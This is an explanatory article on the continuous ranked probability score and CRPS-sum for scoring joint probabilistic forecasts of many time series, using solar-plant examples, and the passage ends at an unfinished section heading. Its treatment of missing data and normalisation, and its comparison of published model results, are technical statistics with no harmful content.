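# CRPS and CRPS-sum: scoring probabilistic forecasts of many series, with complete and with missing data

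## What is being scored when a forecast covers many series at once?

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far a forecast, given as a probability distribution, lies from the value that later occurred. Lower scores are better. CRPS-sum applies the same score to the total of many quantities forecast together. According to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), meteorologists use the CRPS more than any other score for real-valued quantities. Machine-learning researchers rank their forecasting models by both scores.

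Each series here is a time series, a quantity recorded at regular intervals, such as the hourly output of a solar plant. A point forecast gives one number for each future hour. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution over the values that could occur, from which a user can take a mean, a range, or the chance of falling below some level. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists hospital planners, power-system operators and financial risk managers among the people who need the whole distribution, because their decisions depend on how uncertain the future is.

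### Tomorrow's output from several solar plants

Suppose a company runs a network of solar plants. Today it must choose which plants to close for maintenance tomorrow and how much electricity to promise its buyers for each hour. If it delivers less than it promised, it pays a fine. Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, write the company's profit as

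profit = Σₜ [ sₜ − λ · max(0, sₜ − Σᵢ aᵢ pᵢₜ) ]

where sₜ is the amount promised for hour t, pᵢₜ is what plant i produces in that hour, aᵢ is 1 if the plant is running and 0 if it is closed, and λ is the fine per missing unit, which is larger than 1.

To decide how much to promise, the company needs the distribution of the plants' total output, not just its expected value. Each extra unit promised earns one unit but incurs a penalty of λ units if the total falls short, so the best promise is the level that the total falls below with probability 1/λ. With λ = 10, the company should promise an amount that it will fail to deliver one time in ten.

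Separate forecasts for each plant cannot provide this. Suppose two plants will each produce either 0 or 2 megawatt-hours at noon tomorrow, with equal probability, and the company has promised 2.

| How the plants move together | Total 0 | Total 2 | Total 4 | Chance of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weather at both | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Unrelated weather | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
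| One is clear exactly when the other is cloudy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each plant's own distribution, or marginal distribution, is identical in all three rows. Only the dependence, meaning how the plants move together, differs. A joint distribution covers every plant and every hour at once, so it determines both the marginals and the dependence. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, for a single series over several time steps, infinitely many joint distributions share the same marginals but give different probabilities for events that involve the whole path, such as a five-day loss above some limit.

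For continuous quantities, Sklar's theorem splits any joint distribution exactly into its marginals, which are the distributions of the individual variables, and a copula, a function that holds only the dependence between them. Marcotte and colleagues used this to measure how dependence affects earnings. They fitted a copula-based model to solar data, treated it as the true distribution, and then removed all the correlations while leaving the marginals unchanged. A company that planned with the forecast without correlations, with λ = 10 and at most 50 plants running, earned 2.3% less.

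### Why the forecast is usually a set of samples

It is hard to write down a joint distribution over many series. A standard solar data set has 137 plants, so a day-ahead hourly forecast covers 137 × 24 = 3,288 values. These form about 5.4 million pairs, each with its own correlation, and correlations fully describe the dependence only in special cases such as the Gaussian. With many modern models, there is also no efficient way to calculate the probability density assigned to a given outcome.

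Drawing samples from them is much easier. In *High-Dimensional Multivariate Forecasting with Low-Rank Gaussian Copula Processes* (Salinas, Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues, 2019), a neural network draws one value per series for the next hour, uses those values as input to draw the following hour's, and continues to the end of the horizon. Each run yields one possible outcome for the whole day. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to turn a block of random noise into a complete future path in one or two steps. With either method, a user who wants to forecast the total adds up the plants' values within each sample and looks at how the sums are spread.

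Not every forecaster produces such samples. Yao and colleagues report that, as of autumn 2026, most leading time series foundation models (large models trained on many series and then applied to new ones) predict only quantiles of each marginal, which are the levels that the outcome falls below with a stated probability. Anyone who wants a total from these models must assume something about dependence. One common choice draws each value's rank independently, as in the middle row of the table above. Another gives every value in a sample the same rank, so that all plants have a good or bad day together, as in the top row. The model's output gives no reason to prefer either.

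### Scoring rules and honest forecasts

A scoring rule is a function that takes a forecast F and an outcome y and returns a number, S(F, y). Waghmare and Ziegel's definition of a proper scoring rule concerns its average. Let G be the true distribution of the outcome. The rule is proper if, for every F and every G,

average of S(G, y) ≤ average of S(F, y), with y drawn from G.

No forecast can then score better on average than the true distribution. The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G, so that every other forecast scores worse on average.

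A case with two outcomes illustrates this property, using numbers from *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007). A forecaster believes that a plant has probability 0.6 of meeting its target tomorrow. The outcome is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and the score is the squared difference between the outcome and the announced probability, which meteorologists call the Brier score. Lower scores are better. Announcing 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while announcing 0.65 raises it to 0.2425. In general, a forecaster who believes p and announces x expects a score of p(1 − p) + (x − p)². The first term does not depend on the announcement, and the second is zero only when x = p, so announcing p gives the lowest expected score.

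If the score is the absolute gap instead of the squared gap, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.48, and announcing 0.65 lowers it to 0.47. The expected score is p + x(1 − 2p), a straight line in x that slopes downwards when p is above one half. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score, 0.40, by announcing 1. In a contest scored this way, forecasters would announce 0 or 1 even when they were uncertain.

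Forecasters call such misreporting hedging, and *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) traces the term's use in meteorology back to the 1960s. *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (2019) examines hedging for a score used in FluSight, a series of US influenza forecasting competitions.

Propriety is a weaker guarantee than it may sound, particularly for joint forecasts. A rule that scores each plant and hour separately and averages the results can be proper, because the true joint distribution has the true marginals and no forecast has a better expected score than those. But it cannot be strictly proper for the joint forecast, because it would give the three rows of the two-plant table identical scores whatever happened at noon. All proper rules give the true distribution the best expected score, but they can rank two flawed forecasts differently,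 and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that even unlimited data would not remove the disagreement. In practice every forecast is flawed, so the choice of rule matters.

### The usual test

Propriety also doesn't guarantee that an honest forecaster gets the better score on any one day. If the plant misses its target, the honest forecaster from the example scores 0.36, while a colleague who announced a badly mistaken 0.1 scores 0.01. Their scores must be averaged over many outcomes to show which forecaster is better.

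Machine-learning researchers usually compute that average with a rolling-window test, and Salinas and colleagues ran a typical one. They trained each model on all data before a fixed date, then set up test windows after that date with equally spaced starting points. For each window they drew 400 samples from the model and scored them against the observed values. They trained their neural networks only once, before the first window, and reused them for every window. The final score is the average over the hours in each window and over all windows, and the model with the lowest average ranks best.

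Three numbers describe the size of such a test. The number of variables in one forecast, d, is the number of series times the number of time steps ahead. The number of samples drawn from the forecast is m. The number of test windows with observed outcomes is n. Six data sets recur in this literature, and Marcotte and colleagues list the sizes at which researchers commonly use them:

| Data set | Series | Steps ahead | d | n |
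|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates (daily) | 8 | 30 | 240 | 5 |
| Solar output (hourly) | 137 | 24 | 3,288 | 7 |
| Electricity use (hourly) | 370 | 24 | 8,880 | 7 |
| Road traffic (hourly) | 963 | 24 | 23,112 | 7 |
| Taxi rides (half-hourly) | 1,214 | 24 | 29,136 | 57 |
| Wikipedia page views (daily) | 2,000 | 30 | 60,000 | 5 |

The reviewed studies set m, the number of samples, between 100 and 1,000, so the forecast has more variables than samples in every data set except exchange rates. The solar test uses seven outcomes of the full 3,288-value vector, which cover at most a week of weather in Alabama, where the plants are. A researcher can raise m by using more computing time, but raising n, the number of outcomes, takes more data or a shorter training period.

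### Where data go missing

All of this assumes a complete record, but solar records are seldom complete. Pashmchi, Benoit and Kanagawa (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty in Short-Term PV Forecasting under Missing Data*, attribute the gaps to outages, equipment faults, and failures in communication or logging. More than 10% of the values can be missing, and a gap may last for weeks or months. The record from one small installation in Southampton, the case study in *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026), is missing 868 hours, or 9.25%. All but three of those hours fell in six long gaps averaging about six days each.

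The effect of a gap on the score depends on where the gap falls. It may fall in the model's inputs, the past values it forecasts from. Pashmchi and colleagues studied a model that predicts the next hour's output from the previous 24 hours of output and sunlight. They deleted whole weeks from a Serbian record until 29.5% of the output values were gone. Filling each gap with a single estimate produced prediction intervals that were too narrow, because the estimates were treated as measurements. So they filled the gaps several times with random draws from hours of similar sunlight, made a forecast from each filled-in version, and added the spread among those forecasts to the ordinary forecast variance. The intervals widened and contained the outcome closer to the intended share of the time, with about the same point accuracy. Missing inputs make forecasting harder and scores worse, but the outcomes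 are still available, so the average score covers the same plants and hours as before.

Missing outcomes are a different problem. If nobody recorded what a plant produced at noon, the forecast for that plant-hour can't be scored. The average then covers fewer plant-hours, which may be unrepresentative, and the network's total at noon has no observed value. Some evaluators drop the affected data. Yao and colleagues' benchmark for complete forecast paths excludes every task in which missing values prevent one of its scores from being computed, which leaves 94 tasks.

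Forecasts can be missing too. The Forecast Hubs collected COVID-19 predictions from many teams in the United States. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) describes how some teams started later than others and some covered only a few locations. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns against comparing raw scores in this situation, since some targets are harder than others. Suppose one solar forecaster scores 2 on clear days and 10 on cloudy days, and a rival scores 3 and 12. The rival is worse on both kinds of day. If half the test days are cloudy, the first forecaster averages 6, but a rival that submits nothing on cloudy days averages 3 and ranks first.

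### Why data go missing

How much damage missing values do depends on why they are missing. The standard classification of causes comes from the statistician Donald Rubin. *Principled missing data methods for researchers* describes it using a table, often called a mask, with a one for each observed value and a zero for each missing value. The classes differ in what the probability of a zero depends on.

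- **Missing completely at random:** it depends on nothing in the data. A sensor that breaks down by chance, the example in *MVIAnalyzer* (2025), leaves gaps of this type.
- **Missing at random:** it depends only on values that someone did observe. Suppose a plant's radio link drops out more often in high wind, and a weather station on the site records the wind. Among hours with the same recorded wind speed, the gaps fall by chance. The name misleads many newcomers, since the gaps may follow a strong pattern. This case is also broader and more realistic than the first, as *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* points out.
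- **Missing not at random:** it depends on the missing value itself, even after allowing for everything observed. A meter that records nothing when output exceeds its measuring range is one case. *Label-Guided Imputation via Forest-Based Proximities for Improved Time Series Classification* (2025) gives another, sensors that systematically fail in extreme conditions.

If outcomes go missing completely at random, the average score over the remaining plant-hours estimates the same quantity as the full test, from less data. With the overloaded meter, every very bright hour drops out, so the average covers only forecasts for dull and middling weather. The mask alone is often not enough to distinguish these cases. At the Southampton site, nobody recorded what caused the long gaps. If a fault stopped both the power and the logging, the missing outputs were all zeros, and a score computed from the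 surviving hours leaves out the days when the plant produced nothing.

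## What does the CRPS measure?

The CRPS measures the gap between two curves. One is the forecast's cumulative distribution function, F(z), which gives the probability of an outcome of z or less and rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. The other is a step that stands at 0 for every z below the outcome y and at 1 from y upwards. To get the score, square the vertical gap between the curves at each z and add up the squares along the whole axis:

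CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

Here 1{z ≥ y} is the step, equal to 1 if z is at least y and to 0 otherwise.

Suppose a forecast for one solar plant gives equal probability to 0 and 2 megawatt-hours (MWh) at noon, and the plant produces 3 MWh. Between 0 and 2 MWh, the forecast curve is at 0.5 and the step is at 0, so the squared gap is 0.25 over a stretch of 2 MWh, which adds 0.5 MWh to the score. Between 2 and 3 MWh, the forecast curve is at 1 and the step is still at 0, which adds 1 MWh. The score is 1.5 MWh. Probabilities have no unit, so the CRPS is always in the unit of the data.

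### A yes-or-no forecast at every threshold

For any threshold z, F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less. The squared gap at z is the Brier score of this yes-or-no prediction, so the CRPS is the integral of the Brier scores over all thresholds.

The CRPS is usually credited to Matheson and Winkler's *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (1976). In their earlier research report, *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions* (1973), they imagined an experimenter who asks someone for a whole distribution, picks a threshold, and pays by a quadratic score for the yes-or-no prediction at that threshold. Someone who doesn't know the threshold does best by reporting their true beliefs at every threshold. Because the payment depends heavily on the arbitrary choice of threshold, Matheson and Winkler integrated the score over all thresholds.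 According to a footnote, Brown had reached an apparently equivalent rule by a different approach, and *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) credits the CRPS to him.

"Ranked" comes from the ranked probability score, an older score for ordered categories such as low, medium and high output. It adds up the squared differences between the forecast's and the outcome's cumulative probabilities at the category boundaries. If output turns out high, a forecast split evenly between medium and high scores 0.25, while one split evenly between low and high scores 0.5, because low is further from high than medium is. A Brier score that compares the categories one by one gives both forecasts 0.5. "Continuous" means that the thresholds run over every real number instead of a few boundaries. The forecast may still have jumps, as the one for the solar plant does.

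The Brier reading also explains why the CRPS is strictly proper. If G is the true distribution, the expected Brier score p(1 − p) + (x − p)² applies at each threshold with p = G(z) and x = F(z), and adding up over thresholds gives

average CRPS = ∫ G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz + ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz.

The integral of G(1 − G) measures how spread out the outcomes are and does not depend on the forecast. The integral of (F − G)² is zero only if the forecast curve F matches the true curve G everywhere. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) calls this second integral the Cramér distance.

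*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* is the standard treatment. It first circulated as a technical report (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) and appeared in a journal in 2007. It adds the condition that the distributions have a finite mean. Without this condition, the average score is infinite for every forecast, so all forecasts tie. The paper's formulas reverse the sign, so higher scores are better.

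The excess also determines how the CRPS ranks two wrong forecasts, and the ranking may not match a user's needs. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that forecasts get the same average score if their cumulative errors have the same total squared size. A forecast that is 1 MWh too high at every level therefore gets the same average score as one that is 1 MWh too low. The solar company pays a fine only when it delivers too little, so it would much prefer the low one. The ordinary CRPS weights all thresholds equally, but Matheson and Winkler allowed for such cases with a weighting function that makes some thresholds count more than others.

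### Distances between draws

The CRPS has an equivalent form that involves no curves:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E denotes an average over them. E|X − y| is the average distance between a draw and the outcome y, and E|X − X′| measures the forecast's spread. In the solar example, the draws differ from the outcome of 3 by 3 or by 1, an average of 2. Two draws differ by 2 half the time and are equal otherwise, so their average difference is 1. The score is 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, as before.

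The forms agree because |X − y| is the length of the interval between X and y, so its expected value is the integral over thresholds z of the probability that z separates X from y. A threshold z below y separates them if X is z or less, which has probability F(z). Two independent draws fall on opposite sides of z with probability 2F(z)(1 − F(z)), and half of that is F(z)(1 − F(z)). Subtracting this from F(z) leaves F(z)², the squared gap at z. For thresholds above y, the same steps give (1 − F(z))².

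Because the score subtracts half the spread, forecasters get the best average score by reporting their honest forecast. If the score were the average miss alone, they would do best by putting all their probability on the median, the same kind of hedging as under the absolute gap for yes-or-no events. If it subtracted the whole spread, they could lower their scores without limit by announcing ever wider distributions.

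A point forecast puts all its probability on a single value x. Its draws never differ, so the spread is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error |x − y|. Gneiting and Raftery point out that this lets us compare point forecasts directly with full distributions. *Pushing the Limits of Pre-training for Time Series Forecasting* (Woo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the CRPS to compare Autoformer and FEDformer, two neural networks that output only single values, with models that forecast distributions.

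This form is convenient for the sample-based forecasts that most joint models produce, because averages over the m samples can estimate both expectations, with an error that depends on m.

### Pinball loss at every quantile level

Some forecasters publish quantiles instead of samples. A common score for a single quantile is the pinball loss. For a level α between 0 and 1 and a forecast quantile q, it is

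Λ_α(q, y) = α(y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − α)(q − y) if y is below q.

At level 0.1, the loss is 0.1 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast quantile q, and 0.9 for each unit by which it falls short. The average loss is lowest when q is the true 10% quantile.

The solar company faces the same trade-off. Each unit that it produces but did not promise costs it one unit of lost income. With a fine of λ = 10, each unit that it promised but did not produce costs a net 9. Its loss compared with a perfect promise is therefore exactly ten times the pinball loss at level 0.1. The CRPS is twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels:

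CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ Λ_α(F⁻¹(α), y) dα

where F⁻¹(α) is the forecast's α-quantile. For the solar plant, the quantile is 0 at levels below one half and 2 above it. These misses of 3 and 1 contribute 0.75 each, which again gives 1.5.

The threshold and quantile forms both compute the same weighted area between the forecast curve and the step. A point at height α in this region has weight 2α if it lies to the left of the outcome and 2(1 − α) if it lies to the right. Integrating the weight over a vertical slice gives the squared gap at that threshold, and integrating it over a horizontal slice gives twice the pinball loss at that level. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) derives both forms by taking one double integral in either order.

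Weighting all quantile levels equally, as the CRPS does, is a choice. For example, a company that pays a fine of λ = 10 uses only the 10% quantile, and the forecaster with the better CRPS could still have the worse 10% quantile.

### A Gaussian forecast, worked through

For a Gaussian forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has a closed form. Write w = (y − μ)/σ for the outcome's distance from the mean in standard deviations. Then

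CRPS = σ · [ w(2Φ(w) − 1) + 2φ(w) − 1/√π ]

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the forecast is standard normal and the outcome is 0, then w = 0 and the score is 2φ(0) − 1/√π = 0.798 − 0.564 = 0.234. Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues (2022), in *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, used this known value to check numerical approximations of the CRPS.

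This forecast's CRPS is lowest, at 0.234, when the outcome equals the forecast's median, so the average score is higher. If the forecast is perfect, the outcome comes from the forecast distribution, and the average score is E|X − X′| − ½ E|X − X′|, or half the average distance between two independent draws X and X′. For a Gaussian with standard deviation s, that equals s/√π, about 0.564s. The best point forecast averages 0.798s, so forecasting the correct distribution instead lowers the average score by 29%.

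A CRPS value alone isn't enough to judge a forecast, because a forecast that matches the true distribution of a volatile series can score worse than a poor forecast of a calm one.

Now suppose the forecaster gets the mean right but the spread wrong. The expected score is still the average miss minus half the forecast's own spread, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) sets out for any pair of distributions. If the outcomes are standard normal and the forecast has standard deviation σ, that comes to

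√(2/π) · √(1 + σ²) − σ/√π.

An overconfident forecaster with σ = 0.5 averages a CRPS of 0.610, which is 8% worse than the perfect 0.564. An underconfident one with σ = 2 averages 0.656, or 16% worse. Halving the spread raises the score less than doubling it, because a curve that is too wide differs noticeably from the true one over a longer stretch of the axis. Both increases are fairly small, and a test needs many outcomes to detect a difference of 8%.

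### Why not the log score?

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, −log f(y), where f is the forecast's density and y is the observed value. It is also strictly proper, and maximum-likelihood training minimises it. It depends only on the density at y.

Many modern forecasters produce only samples, not a density. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2018) explains that a score based on the density then requires smoothing the samples into one. If the outcome falls in the tail of the samples, that score can depend heavily on the amount of smoothing. The CRPS can be computed from the samples without smoothing.

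Some quantities have no ordinary density. Solar output is exactly zero every night, and rainfall is exactly zero on many days, so a good forecast gives zero a positive probability. Gneiting and Raftery describe a related problem from a 2005 forecasting challenge. When the data can take only certain values, a forecaster can improve the log score by placing very high, narrow spikes of density on those values. Scores based on the cumulative distribution avoid this problem.

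The two scores also react differently to surprises. For a standard normal forecast:

| Distance of the outcome from the mean | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 2.92 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 5.42 |
| 5 | 4.44 | 13.42 |
| 10 | 9.44 | 50.92 |

Far from the forecast mean, the CRPS grows in proportion to the distance, like an absolute error, while the log score grows with the square of the distance. So one faulty meter reading can dominate an average log score but has much less effect on an average CRPS.

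Researchers also disagree about whether a score should reward probability placed near the outcome. Matheson and Winkler objected to density-based rules because they ignore this probability, so a forecast that narrowly misses gets no more credit than one that misses by a lot. By contrast, José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability attached to a small interval around the true value should matter. Gneiting and Raftery find Bernardo's view debatable and side with atmospheric scientists who wanted scores that take distance into account.

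The tolerance of the CRPS is a weakness, most clearly when a forecast wrongly rules out an event. The forecast of 0 or 2 MWh scores 0.5 if the plant produces 2, and also if it produces 1, a value to which the forecast gave no probability. The same weakness appears with rare events. Suppose a plant produces 10 MWh on 99 days out of 100 and nothing on the remaining day. A forecaster who knows this averages 0.099, and one who always forecasts 10 with certainty averages 0.100. Under the log score, the second forecaster gets an infinitely bad score at the first outage. A user who cares mostly about outages would learn little from the CRPS.

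The log score and the CRPS can also rank the same two forecasters in opposite orders. With standard normal outcomes, the overconfident forecaster with σ = 0.5 has an average log score of 2.23, and the underconfident one with σ = 2 has 1.74. The underconfident forecaster therefore ranks better under the log score, but the overconfident one ranks better under the CRPS.

### Averaging over many series

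To score a forecast of many series, evaluators usually compute the CRPS for each series at each time step and average the results to get the marginal CRPS. Each score is in the unit of its own series, so the average has no meaning if one series is in megawatt-hours and another in degrees. Even when the units match, a power plant that produces a hundred times as much as another typically has forecast errors many times larger, so it largely determines the average.

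Machine-learning researchers usually divide by the size of the outcomes. Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, define the scaled CRPS as

scaled CRPS = Σ CRPS(F, y) / Σ |y|

with both sums running over all series, windows and time steps. Woo and colleagues use the mean weighted quantile loss, which divides twice the total pinball loss at each of several levels by the same sum of absolute outcomes and then averages over the levels. On a fixed grid of levels this is an approximation to the scaled CRPS, and their tables label it simply "CRPS". Their pre-trained model scored 0.095 on processor use in Microsoft's Azure cloud, compared with 0.129 for the same kind of model without pre-training. The first figure means that the average CRPS was 9.5% of the average processor use.

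Dividing by one grand total removes the unit but doesn't make the series count equally. Suppose a large plant averages 100 MWh with a CRPS of 5, and a small one averages 1 MWh with a CRPS of 0.5. The scaled CRPS is 5.5/101, or 5.4%. A perfect forecast for the small plant, with a CRPS of zero, would lower it only to 5.0%, even though that plant's original CRPS was half its average output. Dividing each plant's score by its own average output and then averaging gives 27.5%, most of which comes from the small plant. Both figures are valid, but the first measures error relative to total output and the second measures the average relative error per plant. Any such ratio also becomes unstable for series that hover around zero, because the denominator can be tiny.

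Dividing the CRPS by outcomes can also make it improper. Suppose a plant will produce 1 or 3 MWh with equal probability, and the evaluator divides the forecast's CRPS by whatever the plant produces. An honest forecast scores 0.33 on average, while a forecast that gives 75% to the lower value scores a better 0.25, because low outcomes have a smaller denominator and so count for more. With thousands of outcomes in the sum, a single one barely changes the denominator, and the incentive to misreport fades. But the solar test's 23,016 outcomes come from only seven days of shared weather, so its denominator is less steady than it would be with that many independent outcomes.

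Another common step is to divide one forecaster's score by another's. On GiftEval, a benchmark of 23 data sets, Oreshkin and colleagues divide each model's scaled CRPS by that of a seasonal-naive forecast, which repeats the values from the previous season, and then take the geometric mean over data sets. Their best model scored 0.573, so its scaled CRPS was typically 43% below the naive forecast's. On a second benchmark, the M-Series, they averaged the scaled CRPS without this division, and the same model scored 0.097. Because the two scores are calculated differently, comparing them doesn't show which benchmark was harder. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores measured relative to a reference forecast are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, the gain from hedging (reporting a forecast other than the one you believe) becomes negligible as the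 number of independent forecasts grows.

### Dependence between series

With any of these normalisations, the average depends only on the marginals, because each CRPS uses the forecast distribution of one series at one time step. In the earlier two-plant example, each plant's forecast has a CRPS of 0.5 whichever value occurs, so the marginal CRPS is 0.5 for all three kinds of dependence.

The same holds for any sample-based forecast. If we shuffle the 400 samples for each plant and hour independently of all the others, every marginal keeps the same values, so the marginal CRPS doesn't change, but each sample now randomly mixes values from sunny and cloudy days. Marcotte and colleagues' solar forecast without correlations would have had the same marginal CRPS as the original, even though it reduced the company's earnings.

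## What is CRPS-sum, and why did forecasters adopt it?

CRPS-sum adds up the forecast over all series at each time step, adds up the outcomes in the same way, and computes the CRPS of the forecast total against the observed total. The spread of a total depends on how its parts move together, so CRPS-sum, unlike the marginal CRPS, is sensitive to dependence between series.

CRPS-sum comes from the 2019 paper in which Salinas and colleagues presented GP-Copula, a neural network that forecasts up to 2,000 series jointly, including their correlations. They compared it only with models that can draw correlated samples, and reported CRPS-sum as a second score "to account for joint effect", as they wrote in their supplement. This took little extra work, because they already had the joint samples and only had to add up the series within each one before scoring.

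### Scoring a total, step by step

Take the two solar plants that each produce 0 or 2 MWh at noon with equal probability, and suppose the forecaster thinks the weather at the two sites is unrelated. Four samples represent this forecast exactly:

| Sample | Plant A | Plant B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

1. Add the series within each sample. The forecast totals are 0, 2, 2 and 4.
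2. Add the outcomes. If both plants produce 2, the observed total is 4.
3. Compute the CRPS of the forecast totals against the observed total. The totals miss 4 by 2 on average, and two random draws from them differ by 1.5 on average, so the score is 2 − ½ × 1.5 = 1.25 MWh.
4. Repeat for every time step and test window, and average. If the forecast for one o'clock is the same and only one plant produces, the observed total is 2 and the score is 0.25. The average over the two hours is 0.75 MWh.

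The adding has to happen within each sample, so forecasts that consist only of quantiles need an added assumption about dependence first.

Now suppose the forecaster had assumed the same weather at both plants, or opposite weather. Each plant would still have two samples at 0 and two at 2, but the totals would be 0, 0, 4, 4 in one case and 2, 2, 2, 2 in the other. The average CRPS of the total then depends on both the assumed and the true weather:

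| True weather | Forecast assumes same | Forecast assumes unrelated | Forecast assumes opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Unrelated | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Opposite | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The correct forecast has the lowest score in every row. The marginal CRPS is 0.5 in all nine cells. CRPS-sum is proper because the true joint distribution gives the true distribution of the total. It isn't strictly proper for the joint forecast, because a wrong joint distribution can give the same distribution of the total.

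### What a total shows about dependence

The variance of a total contains the covariance of every pair of series:

Var(X₁ + … + X_N) = Σᵢ Var(Xᵢ) + 2 Σ_{i<j} Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

The variance of the total output of 137 solar plants depends on 137 variances and 9,316 covariances, so even weak correlations can dominate it. If each plant's output has a forecast standard deviation of 1 and every pair of plants has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total is about 45. A forecast with the same marginals but no correlations gives a standard deviation of about 12. If the distributions are Gaussian, the CRPS-sum of that forecast is on average 20% above the best possible value, even though its marginal CRPS could not be lower.

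Moghadas, Rodrigo Bonet and colleagues (2026), in *Teger*, use CRPS-sum as their main score for road-traffic forecasts and justify it by this link to the covariances. They compared a forecaster that treats the errors at different road sensors as independent with one that models their correlations. For vehicle counts in Brussels an hour ahead, with a Transformer making the basic forecast, modelling the correlations cut CRPS-sum from 0.172 to 0.079. On one of their Californian data sets, it fell only from 0.099 to 0.094. Some of the gain comes from using the most recent errors to correct the next forecast's mean, rather than from a better-shaped distribution.

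Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FaCoDiff*, separated the effect of dependence between variables from that of the marginals. They took 100 joint samples from their own forecaster and shuffled the sample order separately for each variable, which breaks only the pairing between variables. The CRPS of the total rose by 24% on solar data and by 4% on a weather data set with 21 variables. They also trained their model with and without correlated noise. On the solar data, correlated noise improved the marginal CRPS by 3% and the CRPS of the total by 20%.

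CRPS-sum also responds to errors unrelated to dependence, and it weights them differently from the marginal CRPS. Independent errors partly cancel in the sum, while a bias shared by all series accumulates. If the forecasts for 2,000 Wikipedia pages are each off by about 100 views, independently of one another, the forecast of the total is off by about 4,500. A bias of just over 2 views per page, in the same direction on every page, shifts the total by the same amount, though it would go unnoticed on a single page.

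### The 2019 comparison

Salinas and colleagues computed both scores on the six data sets listed earlier. They divided each model's score by GP-Copula's and averaged the ratios over the data sets, so a ratio of 1.4 means the model scored 40% worse than GP-Copula on average.

The closest competing models were variants of the same recurrent neural network. In the GP variants, a shared network processes each series separately and a compact correlation matrix links the results. In the Vec-LSTM variants, one network processes all series at once. The copula variants first use each series' recent values to transform it to a normal distribution, while the scaled variants only divide each series by its average size.

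| Model | Marginal CRPS ratio | CRPS-sum ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GP-Copula | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Vec-LSTM, correlated noise, copula | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Vec-LSTM, independent noise, scaled | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| GP, scaled | 2.0 | 3.4 |

Two classical econometric models, VAR and GARCH, came out between 6 and 11 times worse than GP-Copula on both scores.

GP-Copula has the best marginal CRPS and CRPS-sum. The copula version of Vec-LSTM is second by marginal CRPS, and the version with independent noise is second by CRPS-sum. The independent-noise model can still draw correlated samples because each sampled hour feeds into the network's forecast for the next, so a sample that starts high for many series can stay high.

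The averages depend heavily on single data sets. The scaled GP model's ratio of 3.4 comes almost entirely from Wikipedia, where its CRPS-sum was 17 times GP-Copula's. On the other five data sets the two models' scores were within about 30% of each other, and the scaled GP model was slightly better on electricity. The scores also depend on the implementation. When the team rewrote GP-Copula for GluonTS, a public forecasting library, and changed some training details, its CRPS-sum fell by 36% on Wikipedia and rose by 20% on solar.

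On individual data sets, the two scores can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders:

| Data set | Model | Marginal CRPS | CRPS-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Vec-LSTM, independent noise, scaled | 0.379 | **0.133** |
| Wikipedia | Vec-LSTM, correlated noise, copula | **0.247** | 0.241 |
| Solar | GP-Copula | **0.371** | 0.337 |
| Solar | Vec-LSTM, correlated noise, copula | 0.384 | **0.319** |
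| Traffic | TLAE | **0.097** | 0.069 |
| Traffic | Transformer MAF | 0.134 | **0.056** |

The Wikipedia reversal is far larger than the variation between the three training runs of each model. The copula model forecast individual pages much better, but its errors must have cancelled less when the pages were summed. The solar reversal is within the variation between runs and could be chance. *CSDI* (Tashiro, Song and colleagues, 2021) copied the traffic figures from the papers that introduced TLAE and Transformer MAF, two other neural forecasters, so part of the traffic gap may come from differences in how the two teams computed their scores.

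In most of these rows CRPS-sum is well below the marginal CRPS, but that doesn't mean the models have captured the dependence between series. For a correct forecast, the average CRPS of the total cannot exceed the sum of the average CRPS values of the individual series, and the two are equal only if all series move in lockstep. Otherwise errors partly cancel, so the total is easier to forecast in relative terms than single series.

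### How one paper's score became a standard

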